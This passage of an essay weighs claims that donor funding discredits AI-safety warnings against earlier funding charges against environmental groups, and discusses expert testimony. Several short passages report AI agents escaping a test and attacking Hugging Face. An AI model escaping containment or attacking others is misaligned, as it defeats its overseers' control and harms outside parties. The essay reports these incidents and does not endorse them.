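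The method was close to Weiss-Blatt's. In 92 pages of case studies, the staff traced grants from foundations to charities and on to campaign groups, taking many of the figures from tax forms that nonprofits must publish. They counted more than $250 million for 15 organisations, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The ‘Billionaire’s Club’ Behind the Green Movement*. That included $58 million for the Nature Conservancy, which spends heavily on buying and protecting land, so much of its share may not have funded campaigning.

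The best evidence came from internal government emails, which showed that a Rockefeller foundation had paid an employee of Resources for the Future, an environmental research group, to work at the White House Council on Environmental Quality. Michelle DePass, a senior EPA official, wrote that this person would "stake our claim" there. The arrangement looks much like Horizon's fellowships a decade later and deserves the same complaint about disclosure. In other emails Lisa Jackson, who ran the EPA and used the name "Richard Windsor" on one account, discussed how to "solidify the connection" with foundations attending a donors' event.

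The staff also found money they could not trace. More than 40% of the Sea Change Foundation's funding in 2010 and 2011 came from one company in Bermuda that seemed to exist only on paper. The staff conceded that secrecy was legal in itself but suspected that some charities were breaking tax law by passing donations to groups that worked on elections.

The Republicans on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee had a weaker case when they claimed that some citizens' movements were fake. They gave Bold Nebraska, which opposed the Keystone XL oil pipeline, as an example of "faux grassroots". The Washington Times (2014) described it as a local group receiving "millions in out-of-state funding", but the grants to it listed in the article are far smaller. The Tides Foundation, a Californian charity that passes on other people's donations, gave Bold Nebraska $140,000 between 2010 and 2013.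 Tides also gave $2.4 million to a San Francisco advocacy group, which sent Bold Nebraska $15,000. The total of $155,000 over about four years would pay for one or two organisers, and it is not evidence of whether the Nebraskans who joined objected to a pipeline on their land.

The staff also described news coverage of a study critical of fracking, which extracts gas by pumping fluid into rock. The Park Foundation in New York had supported the study. A news organisation that Park funded reproduced a story about it through a media project that Park also funded, and a film-maker whom Park had backed shared the story on Twitter. The example reappears in The Intercept's *TigerSwan Billionaire’s Club Presentation* (2017), a set of slides in which a private security firm reused the staff's text. The study could still have been correct, but one donor supported both the research and the people who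 spread the story about it, which is a closer connection than accusers have shown in Tarbell's case.

### Replies and consequences

An EPA spokeswoman denied that outside money influenced the agency's policies, telling The Washington Times that its leadership alone was responsible for its decisions. Jane Kleeb, Bold Nebraska's director, pointed out that Republican senators had taken $6 million from the fossil fuel industry since 1999. Jamie Henn of the climate group 350.org called it a "conspiracy theory" that a secret club could control a movement of millions.

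Kleeb's reply was a fair accusation of hypocrisy, but it didn't address the facts about her own funding. Lee Fang made a better argument in The Nation's *Does Senator Vitter Really Think Cancer Prevention Groups and Wildlife Nonprofits Are*. He wrote that the staff had described almost no wrongdoing by the groups and had mostly copied budgets and board lists from public forms. He also noted that Vitter had co-sponsored a lung cancer bill that the American Lung Association, one of the groups accused of spreading "bogus propaganda", had helped to pass.

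DeSmog's *Koch-Tied Roots of Senator Vitter's Green Billionaires Club Environmental Attack Report* (2014) used the same method against Vitter's report. It traced the early career of Kristina Moore, whose name was in the Vitter file's metadata, to groups tied to the Koch brothers, who own a large oil and chemicals business. DeSmog could not tell whether she was the only author. Her former employers are a poor guide to whether the Sea Change figures are right, just as a foundation's name is a poor guide to whether a study of fracking is right.

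California Policy Center's *The Dead Billionaire’s Club That Runs the Environmental Movement* agreed that a handful of foundations had taken over the movement, but called the name "Billionaire's Club" misleading because in most cases the billionaires were dead.

Republicans used the report to justify further inquiries. On 2 September, Vitter and Representative Darrell Issa demanded documents from the EPA and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a large environmental group. They alleged that NRDC had drafted the agency's proposed limits on carbon from power stations, an allegation similar to the one Senator Cruz would later make about RAND and Biden's order on AI. In *House Oversight, Senate EPW Launch Investigation into Improper NRDC Influence Over EPA* (2014), the House Oversight Committee added that NRDC had received about $1.9 million from the EPA since January 2009. In NRDC's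 *Climate Deniers Are Uninterested in Debating the Need to Address Climate Change* (2014), a spokesman replied that the Republicans were acting as if fighting for public health were "an un-American activity".

Vitter promised hearings and subpoenas if his party won the Senate that November, which it did. The EPA still finished its rule in 2015. The Supreme Court suspended the rule the next year, in a case about the agency's legal powers, not donors.

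### Krause and the oil sands

The Canadian version of the charge began with Vivian Krause, a researcher who had worked in salmon farming and became curious about the American foundations that paid for campaigns against it. From about 2010 she wrote mainly about grants to opponents of the oil sands, the deposits of heavy, tar-like oil in northern Alberta. American foundations must list their grants in public tax filings, so she could trace money from California to a group in Vancouver without anyone's cooperation.

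Krause argued that the grants amounted to a campaign to keep Alberta's oil from reaching overseas buyers, which would leave the United States as almost the only customer and let it buy at a discount. Her critics faulted her for accepting speaking fees from oil and mining groups.

Jason Kenney took up Krause's argument and became Alberta's premier in 2019. The Alberta politics blog daveberta.ca quotes a speech in which he spoke of "economic sabotage" and told the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, Tides and other organisations that their "days of pushing around Albertans with impunity just ended". Krause had supplied Kenney with sums from public records, roughly as Weiss-Blatt would later do for Sacks. Kenney went further than Sacks and ordered a public inquiry.

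### What Alberta's inquiry found

Kenney's government appointed Steve Allan, a forensic accountant from Calgary, in July 2019. Under his original terms, as the law firm Miller Thomson quotes them, he was to investigate foreign organisations that had shown "an intent harmful or injurious to the Alberta oil and gas industry". The government extended his deadline four times and raised his budget from C$2.5 million to C$3.5 million.

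Allan could have compelled witnesses to testify but chose not to, citing the cost and the number who lived outside Alberta. He also held no public hearings. He interviewed more than 100 people, invited written submissions and hired the accounting firm Deloitte, which examined about 200,000 documents, including those Krause had used. He also reviewed earlier investigations, including *The Chain of Environmental Command*.

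The final report of the Alberta Public Inquiry into Anti-Alberta Energy Campaigns (2021) put foreign funding of Canadian environmental initiatives at C$1.28 billion between 2003 and 2019. Canadian charities received C$925 million of this, and the other C$352 million funded work on Canada by groups in the United States.

Deloitte searched the grant descriptions for relevant words to find the part aimed at Alberta's oil. The matching grants came to C$54.1 million, about 4% of the total. That is a little over C$3 million a year, about as much as Alberta spent on the whole inquiry.

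The search would have missed a grant for "general support" that the recipient then spent on fighting pipelines. Allan said he could not trace the money precisely, because donations to an organisation mix with its other income. CTV News' *Alberta public inquiry finds no wrongdoing in anti-oilsands campaign* reported a maximum of C$3.5 million a year, which is more definite than Allan's figures allow. The Government of Alberta, by contrast, expects the C$54.1 million to be a serious undercount. Even if the true figure were three times as high, nearly seven-eighths of the foreign money would have gone to other purposes.

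Allan did find a plan for a campaign against Alberta's oil sands. In the summer of 2006 the province had parked a 180-tonne oil-sands truck on the National Mall in Washington as part of a festival, and an NRDC campaigner recalled thinking that Alberta had "brought this fight to us". By 2008, organisers had drawn up papers for a "Tar Sands Campaign" of research, documentaries, lawsuits and protests. They proposed a coordination centre that would "remain invisible to the outside" and have some authority to direct funds. They also wrote that the biggest foundations had a "vested interest in exercising some control", although the campaign groups were to work out the strategy together.

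But he found no wrongdoing. "No individual or organization, in my view, has done anything illegal," he wrote, as quoted in CTV News' *Alberta inquiry finds no wrongdoing in anti-oilsands campaign despite foreign funds*. He said the groups had exercised their right to free speech and had not spread misinformation. The finding on misinformation is limited, because Allan had announced in January 2021 that he would make no findings about climate science.

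When the government released the report that October, the energy minister, Sonya Savage, accepted that it "didn't suggest anything illegal was going on". According to Global News (2021), she maintained that the environmentalists had still been wrong to oppose projects that would have brought the province jobs and money. That is a reasonable political disagreement, but it doesn't require a forensic investigation of the environmentalists' funding.

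### Criticism and lawsuits

The groups complained most about the process. Greenpeace Canada said several of them had less than a month to answer Allan's draft findings. In the David Suzuki Foundation's *Commissioner Allan’s final report proves the inquiry was a pointless but dangerous*, the targeted organisations called the inquiry one-sided and unconstitutional. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, took a milder tone. In its *Statement on the Release of the Alberta Public Inquiry*, it welcomed the finding on free speech and noted that this was its first public inquiry in 30 years.

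Critics also objected to research that Allan had commissioned. A Greenpeace Canada submission (2021) cited a legal blog's critique titled "Textbook Climate Denialism". Allan could reply that he had taken no position on the science, but then it is hard to see why an inquiry into funding needed the research.

Ecojustice, an environmental law charity, asked a court to stop the inquiry, arguing that it was politically motivated and that Allan appeared biased. It lost its request for an injunction and its main case. The rulings let the inquiry continue, but they don't prove that it was fair. In early 2022 several of the groups sued Kenney for defamation over how he had described Allan's findings.

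### The five claims compared

All three sets of accusers led with a large total that covered much more than the activity they objected to.

| Accuser | Headline total | What it counts | Part tied to the disputed campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Republican staff, 2014 | Over $250 million | Money for 15 groups | No figure |
| Allan, 2021 | C$1.28 billion | Foreign money for Canadian environmental work | C$54.1 million |
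| Weiss-Blatt | About $1.1 billion or $1.5 billion | Donations for work on existential risk from AI, including technical research | No figure |

Nobody has searched the descriptions of AI grants the way Deloitte did for Alberta, so we don't know how much of Weiss-Blatt's total paid for campaigns. Such a search would take little effort, and the accusers could run one.

The charge of concentrated funding is stronger against AI safety groups than it ever was against environmental ones. The Senate staff named about a dozen foundations, and Allan found 13 funders of the groups he studied. Many of those groups also had large paying memberships. In AI safety, one grantmaker supplies more than two-thirds of the philanthropic money. Its main donors are also alive, so unlike a long-dead founder, they can change their minds about a grantee.

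The evidence of coordination was stronger in Alberta than in the AI case. The Tar Sands Campaign's papers describe a shared target and a hidden centre, while those making the charge about AI have found a grant for "messaging cohesion", an openly advertised draft bill and a well-timed resignation. But the campaign's papers may not describe what later happened. Allan himself quoted a commentator who told Krause and Kenney that they were mistaking dozens of campaigns, "a movement of movements", for one. Adelstein made the same point about AI, replying to Sacks that the field is more fragmented than it looks.

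Allan thought the campaigns might have helped to stop some projects but could not find that they alone had stopped or delayed any. Oil prices had fallen by almost half in 2014, and companies were investing less everywhere. The public's unease about AI is similarly hard to attribute to donors, because ChatGPT and the attack on Hugging Face could also have contributed to it.

Environmental groups and Alberta's government both had reason to exaggerate the campaigns' power. The groups claimed credit for cancelled pipelines because success attracts donations, and the government repeated their claims because they made its opponents look powerful. The government's list of key findings includes more than 1,000 divestments "representing $8 trillion", although Allan attributed that figure to the movement's supporters. The same could happen with AI, so a safety group's annual appeal to donors is weak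 evidence of its influence, whichever side quotes it.

The three charges differ most on motive. The Senate staff alleged that donors wanted to restrict fossil fuels, which most of the donors would have readily admitted. Krause's theory about cheap oil for Americans supplied a selfish motive, but Allan did not adopt it. He accepted that many campaigners had "an honest concern about the threats of climate change". He added that their organisations, like businesses, had to keep money coming in, and that this encouraged them to present uncertain future dangers as immediate. Allan therefore found the loop between funding and alarm that the phrase "doomer-industrial complex" describes, but he did not find a conspiracy. Critics who make the charge about AI can also point to the donors' shares in Anthropic, which have no close equivalent in his report.

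On the discount claim, neither investigation gave a reason to disbelieve the warnings. Vitter seems to have understood that funding could not settle whether the warnings were true. That October he sent five of his staff's reports to every Republican in Congress, and one of them was about climate science itself (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, 2014). Readers who found the case against the scientists weak had little reason to be persuaded by the list of foundations.

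### Where the parallel breaks down

Some accusers make the comparison with environmentalism themselves. Andreessen put existential risk and sustainability on the same list of demoralising ideas, and Trump said in September 2026 that the people predicting destruction by AI had predicted it from climate change too. The comparison may weaken their case a little, because their side made this accusation against the climate movement for more than a decade, and a government sympathetic to them, with a budget and subpoena power, found nothing improper.

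The precedent doesn't help defenders of AI safety groups much either, because the science of AI risk is less settled. By 2014 the UN's climate panel had concluded that humans were very probably the main cause of recent warming. Thousands of researchers had checked the measurements, and most of them had never had a grant from Tides or Park. Experts disagree widely about whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, and no one can measure that danger the way they can measure warming. Narrower warnings, such as that AI agents might break out of a test, have had some confirmation. Someone who distrusts climate foundations can consult the climate research instead. This is harder to do for AI risk, because Coefficient Giving paid for much of the independent research on it.

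The companies also behave differently. Oil companies mostly fought the groups that wanted to restrict them, whereas the chief executives of several leading AI developers have issued the warnings themselves, and Anthropic pays for a campaign for stricter rules. This makes the suspicion of a plot by outsiders much less plausible than it was for climate. The suspicion of regulatory capture is more plausible, because oil executives had no obvious reason to invent global warming, although Sam Altman has plenty of reasons not to tell customers that his product could kill them.

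The fight over coal offers a partial precedent. In 2012 Time reported that the Sierra Club had accepted more than $25 million from the natural gas industry, mostly from people connected with the gas company Chesapeake Energy, for its campaign against coal-fired power. Gas companies stood to sell more fuel if coal plants closed. The campaigners' case against coal did not depend on the money, but the Sierra Club had kept the source from its members. This case is closer to Anthropic's gifts to Public First than anything in the Senate staff's case studies, except that the rules Anthropic supports would also bind Anthropic.

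### Chinese money and data centres

In 2026, critics revived the older charge against environmental funding, this time over data centres and China. Late in 2025, a group of Republican state attorneys general had complained to the federal government about Energy Foundation China, which funds work on climate policy. They alleged that it presents itself as an American nonprofit although it has at most three employees in a shared San Francisco office and about 80 in Beijing (Montana Department of Justice, 2025).

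By June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee were claiming "strong evidence" that campaigns linked to China were partly fuelling opposition to data centres (Scott, 2026, *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers*). On 10 June, Senator Cotton then asked the Justice Department for an investigation concerning the groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an entrepreneur in Shanghai (Nomani, 2026, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid to 'kneecap' American*).

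The most detailed allegation came on 22 September, when two House chairmen, Jason Smith of the Ways and Means Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, wrote to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the head of the tax service, Frank Bisignano. They asked whether tax-exempt groups had knowingly served foreign interests and whether intermediaries had hidden the source of the money. Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*, presented the letter as an allegation against the Chinese Communist Party itself.

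RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) gives the fullest account of the letter and supports the chairmen. The chairmen alleged that Singham's network had moved $278 million into American advocacy groups through shell companies and an anonymous charitable fund. They also cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which tied the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small Marxist party, to 21 campaigns against data centres in 14 states. The institute said the campaigns had contributed to ten temporary bans, one permanent ban and the rejection or abandonment of four projects.

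This argument doesn't fully connect the network's money to the party's campaigns. Eugene Puryear co-founded both the party and BreakThrough News, an outlet in the network, and the outlet's editor-in-chief sits on the party's central committee, so it is reasonable to ask whether money also passed between the network and the party. But the $278 million covers everything the network did, and Fox News' *Lawmakers press for probe of Chinese diaspora groups alleged election interference* associates the same sum with protests about Iran and other causes. As in Alberta, the figure that matters is the amount spent on the disputed campaigns, which the chairmen did not give. The party's presence in 21 disputes also doesn't show that residents would have welcomed the data centres without it.

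The evidence of Chinese interference online is firmer. In June OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that it named "Data Center Bandwagon". The users wrote their instructions in Chinese, posed as Americans and produced posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI thought they probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. In August X found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, of which roughly 200 were posting about data centres.

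OpenAI needs many data centres, so it had a motive to blame the opposition on China. Instead, it said the operators had exploited existing local arguments about energy prices, and it did not describe ordinary opponents as foreign agents. The chairmen were less careful. Smith called the network "a machine with Shanghai Singham at the helm" and denied that it was an organic movement.

The accused have said little. Singham and the groups he funds did not answer Fox News's questions about the $278 million, though he told The New York Times in 2023 that he did not take instructions from any government or party. BreakThrough News and two other organisations in the network refused to give Congress documents, and subpoenas followed in July. Their refusal leaves the public with only the accusers' account of the money, though it does not prove guilt.

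RedState's description of the letter does not mention the donors in Weiss-Blatt's account, such as Moskovitz, Tallinn and Coefficient Giving, and a Marxist party has little in common with a foundation that also pays for work on economic growth. The two networks do share a cause, because Humans First, which the Center for AI Safety helped to set up, has also organised protests against data centres. Someone who opposes a data centre in New Jersey could therefore be accused of working for both Beijing and Silicon Valley billionaires, even if they have never heard of either network.

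## Does a warning count for less because of who paid for it?

A reader who accepts everything the accusers have documented about money still has to decide how far to believe the warnings. According to Johnston, the accusers think anyone who traces the grants will see that the fears are baseless. Drawing that conclusion from the grants alone is the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim false because of where it came from.

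*The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) illustrates the mistake with a man called Jason, who believes that the cube root of 27 is 3 because he hit his head as a child. His belief is true even though a head injury is a terrible reason to hold it.

Ward nevertheless defends a modest way of arguing from a belief's origins. A belief Jason got from an unreliable source may still be true, but he has less reason to hold it than he thought, at least until somebody checks it. A neighbour who can't work out cube roots would be foolish to take his word for this one. Similarly, the fact that Moskovitz paid for a report on AI doesn't show that the report is wrong, but it can be a good reason to ask for the data.

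### Taking somebody's word

Lawyers may attack a witness's honesty because the jury has only the witness's word for what happened. TRU Pressbooks' *Fallacies of relevance*, a logic textbook, contrasts this with an argument, which anyone can assess without knowing who made it. Warnings about AI come in both forms. A researcher who publishes the code for an experiment in which a model deceives its users lets other researchers repeat it. If she then says that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, she is asking people to trust her judgment, and it is fair to ask who pays her.

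Most people can't repeat the experiment either. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered their position in *Experts* (2001), which asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
- how many other experts agree
- what credentials they have
- what interests and biases they have
- how often they have been right before

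The accusers are therefore entitled to raise the experts' interests, but they seldom mention the other four kinds of evidence, some of which favours the people they accuse. Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, an editorial from The Economist, calls the movement "admirable, but dangerous". It credits effective altruists with repeatedly predicting the rapid progress of AI, and adds that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios from their old blog posts. This record is a reason to take their forecasts about the technology seriously, whoever paid for the blogs, but a weaker reason to trust their forecasts of extinction, because nobody can have a record of predicting extinction correctly.

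Ignoring every expert with an interest would not solve the problem. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a layperson should do when all the experts may be biased, or when nobody can tell which ones are, and suggests that we are usually in this situation. In AI, many of the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that sell them.

### What ten warnings are worth

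Funding matters most to readers who are impressed by how many experts agree. Suppose a reader thinks the odds of some danger are 1 to 1,000, and an expert then warns about it. If the reader thinks the expert would be twice as likely to warn about a real danger as about a false one, the warning doubles the odds to 2 to 1,000.

If nine more experts reach the same conclusion separately, each doubles the odds again. After ten doublings the odds are 1,024 to 1,000, so the danger is slightly more likely than not. But if the nine are only repeating the first expert, they would have said the same thing whether or not the danger was real, so the odds stay at 2 to 1,000.

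Most real cases fall somewhere in between. In the middle row of the table, six of the ten experts rely on a single report and the other four did their own work, so there are five separate sources.

| How the ten warnings arose | Separate sources | Odds multiplied by | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert worked separately | 10 | 1,024 | 51% |
| Six rely on one report, four worked separately | 5 | 32 | 3% |
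| All ten repeat one expert | 1 | 2 | 0.2% |

Goldman doubted that a layperson should simply side with the larger group of experts, and gave the example of a guru with slavish followers. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agreed that counting experts is often a bad idea but argued that people who depend on one another for their opinions can still add evidence. A follower who would leave if he caught the guru in a mistake provides a little evidence by staying. Suppose that each of the nine repeaters checks the first expert's work just enough to multiply the odds by 1.2. Together the ten warnings then multiply the odds by about 10, compared with 2 if the repeaters checked nothing and 1,024 if all ten experts were independent.

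A funding map like Weiss-Blatt's does not show how many independent sources the warnings have. Two laboratories with the same donor may have run different experiments on different models, and two unpaid bloggers may both have taken their whole argument from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A reader can use the map to decide where to look for copying, but has to check what each warning relies on to find out whether any took place.

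The map also points to a problem that can arise even when researchers don't copy one another. Suppose that 60% of all researchers would warn about a danger if it were real and 30% would if it were not, so a typical warning doubles the odds that the danger is real. If a donor hires ten people who would all give the warning in either case, their ten warnings are no evidence of the danger, however independently they work. Campos and Schiff's account of a "near-monoculture" makes this a serious worry about AI safety groups. The best test would be to find out what the researchers believed before they applied for the money.

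### Warnings from outside the network

Some well-known people who warn about AI do not owe their careers to these donors. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. Google had employed him for a decade, and he had invested in Cohere, which builds language models, so his known financial interests mostly gave him reason to reassure people. The donors helped to publicise his opinion, because he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that the donor-funded Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, but there appears to be no public record of a grant to him from the donors Weiss-Blatt names.

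Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, has closer ties. Open Philanthropy gave his institute in Montreal $2.4 million in 2017 for research on AI safety, partly for his own group. Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy were also among the first backers of LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025 to develop safer AI. But Bengio was already one of the most cited scientists in his field, and he says he changed his mind about the danger because of ChatGPT, which came out more than five years after the 2017 grant.

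Anyone counting these two should also count Yann LeCun, who shared the same Turing Award and has repeatedly dismissed the danger. When an expert looks at the evidence and isn't worried, we should think the danger somewhat less likely. LeCun had his own interest, since he worked for Meta for more than a decade.

People who resign from AI companies often give up money, which is better evidence that they are sincere than that they are independent. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. But he had worked for research groups within the donors' network before he joined the company. Jan Leike complained that year that OpenAI was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, and then joined Anthropic, a competitor. Coxon gave up equity too, but friends in the AI safety community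 helped spread his warning.

The chief executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026 do not live on grants either. But Altman agreed with Amodei's essay within an hour, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), and Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Both men had talked about the risks for years, so their opinions count for something, but a reader shouldn't count their endorsements that day as separate investigations.

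Critics can answer that money can spread an idea without reaching everyone who believes it. Donors support institutes, the institutes publish arguments, and a scientist who has never applied for a grant finds one convincing. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* is sceptical of the movement and describes how its ideas slowly spread from the discussion site LessWrong into the mainstream. The critics' answer has some force, because someone who warns about AI without receiving any money may still not be an independent source. But when an expert such as Hinton examines an argument using his own knowledge of neural networks and accepts it, he adds something that a person who only repeats it does not. The basic idea also predates the donors, since Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, warned in the 1950s that machines might take control.

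The Hinternet gives another reason for doubt, unrelated to money. It suggests that doomerism may be a general condition of our time, which people apply to climate change and then to AI without examining why it attracts them. That might explain why some people are so ready to believe the warnings. But like the charge about funding, this argument concerns where the alarm comes from, so it can justify more checking but can't show that any particular warning is false.

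The public can believe some warnings without much trust in donor-funded researchers. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped their test until it heard from Hugging Face, the company they had attacked. Both companies say the attack happened. This supports the warning that AI agents can escape a test, but it is much weaker evidence that they will one day kill everyone.

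### The accusers' money

If a financial interest makes a warning less credible, it should do the same for a reassurance. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, defends this kind of reply with an old example. Critics call a sportsman barbaric for killing hares for fun, and he asks why they eat meat. His question doesn't prove that hunting is right, but it is fair to expect them to explain how his conduct differs from theirs.

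The New York Times published a long investigation of David Sacks's finances on 30 November 2025, three weeks after Fortune reported his post about the Doomer Industrial Complex. The newspaper counted 708 technology investments in his disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies might help. emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025), a blog post hostile to Sacks, says the article also examined his part in sharing AI technology with the United Arab Emirates.

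Sacks replied on X with a complaint of about 1,500 words and a much longer letter from defamation lawyers. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest. She said that he had followed the ethics rules, that government service had cost him money, and that he wanted "the entire American tech stack" to win. The number of investments doesn't show how much they were worth, and a company with "ties to AI" may just use it in an ordinary product. But Sacks, with hundreds of such investments, is in a poor position to argue that money discredits other people's opinions about AI.

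Andreessen and other technology investors and executives then defended Sacks, and he reposted much of the praise. Counting these endorsements calls for as much care as counting ten warnings from AI safety groups, because many of the people praising him work in the same industry and stood to gain from the same policies.

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the French developer Mistral, and he has long sat on Meta's board. He argued that someone who takes a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, so is someone who owns shares that could lose value if the public panicked. His stake is also more direct than Moskovitz's, because Moskovitz has promised any return from Anthropic to his philanthropy.

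None of this shows that Sacks and Andreessen are wrong. Sacks's figure of more than $1 billion was probably about right, and readers can check it without trusting him. They have more reason to consider his investments when he predicts that regulation would let China take the lead, because they can't check that prediction in a grant database.

### How people react when they learn who paid

Experiments suggest that people discount a message when they learn who funded it, but not always by the right amount. In an experiment published in The New England Journal of Medicine in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American doctors to judge summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and named funder. The doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary named a drug company as the funder as when it named the government's National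 Institutes of Health. They marked down rigorous trials about as much as sloppy ones.

The doctors were right to discount company-funded trials somewhat, because a company can hide unfavourable results. But they could see how well each trial was designed, and they should have trusted the well-designed ones more than they did. A reader who learns that Coefficient Giving paid for a study of AI could also give too little weight to the study's design.

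Disclosure can also fail to protect people. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to reveal their incentive, they exaggerated more than when they could hide it, and the participants didn't discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

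Political advertising is closer to the fight over AI. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found in 2013 that an attack advertisement from an unfamiliar group did less damage to its target when people learned about the group's donors. The same may be true of AI groups on both sides that have uninformative names. No published experiment appears to have tested how people react to a warning about AI when they learn that Moskovitz paid for it, or to a reassurance when they learn that Andreessen did.

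### Singer, Adelstein and the best reply to them

Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine inspired effective altruism's founders, defended the movement in a newspaper column after the White House memo came out. In the column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he says the memo describes him as the movement's philosophical touchstone and repeats his most controversial opinions on other subjects without showing that they influenced the movement. The Economist made a similar complaint about the administration, writing that critics found it easier "to play the nerd than the ball".

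Singer also argues that the attacks misunderstand the movement's purpose. He cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with it, in which 61% wanted its resources spent on the present suffering of people and animals and 35% preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. In the Associated Press interview *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*, he called the idea that effective altruism is all about slowing AI "a complete mischaracterization". Like Robinson's similar reply, this argument defends the movement as a whole, but the discount claim is about the people in it who warn about AI, however few they are. Singer himself says the movement has become much more concerned about AI since the survey.

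Singer's change of emphasis is more relevant. He says he has never been a doomer, and he often criticised other effective altruists for focusing too much on extinction. He now thinks that controlling AI is urgent because it could do enormous harm without killing everyone. A warning from someone who used to resist the subject counts for more than one from someone who has always warned about it, although Singer is hardly an outsider.

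Matthew Adelstein replied that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people believe in it, and as a point of logic he is right. But he had just told Roytburg that even AI developers think there is a few-percent chance of human extinction, which is an appeal to testimony. If the developers' opinion is a reason to worry, it matters how they came to hold it. Effective altruists helped to start both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the developers are not a fully independent check on the movement.

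Critics on the left have a related reply about which ideas donors chose to support. The New Republic argues that Silicon Valley's rich helped longtermism rise because it gave them a moral excuse for their wealth. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Alice Crary notes that Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism alone. If donors pay for ideas that flatter them, the public will hear more from people who hold those ideas, whether or not the ideas are true. Adelstein's reply doesn't address this, because a reader who counts the warnings will still overestimate how many experts would have given them without the money.

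That reply justifies giving much less weight to the number of people issuing warnings, and perhaps none to those whom donors chose because they were already alarmed. But a warning that carries no information multiplies the odds of danger by 1, which leaves the reader as worried as before. To show that the danger is less likely, the accusers would need different evidence, such as well-paid researchers having spent years looking for signs of trouble that they should have found if the danger were real, and having found none. That would be hard to argue after the attack on Hugging Face.
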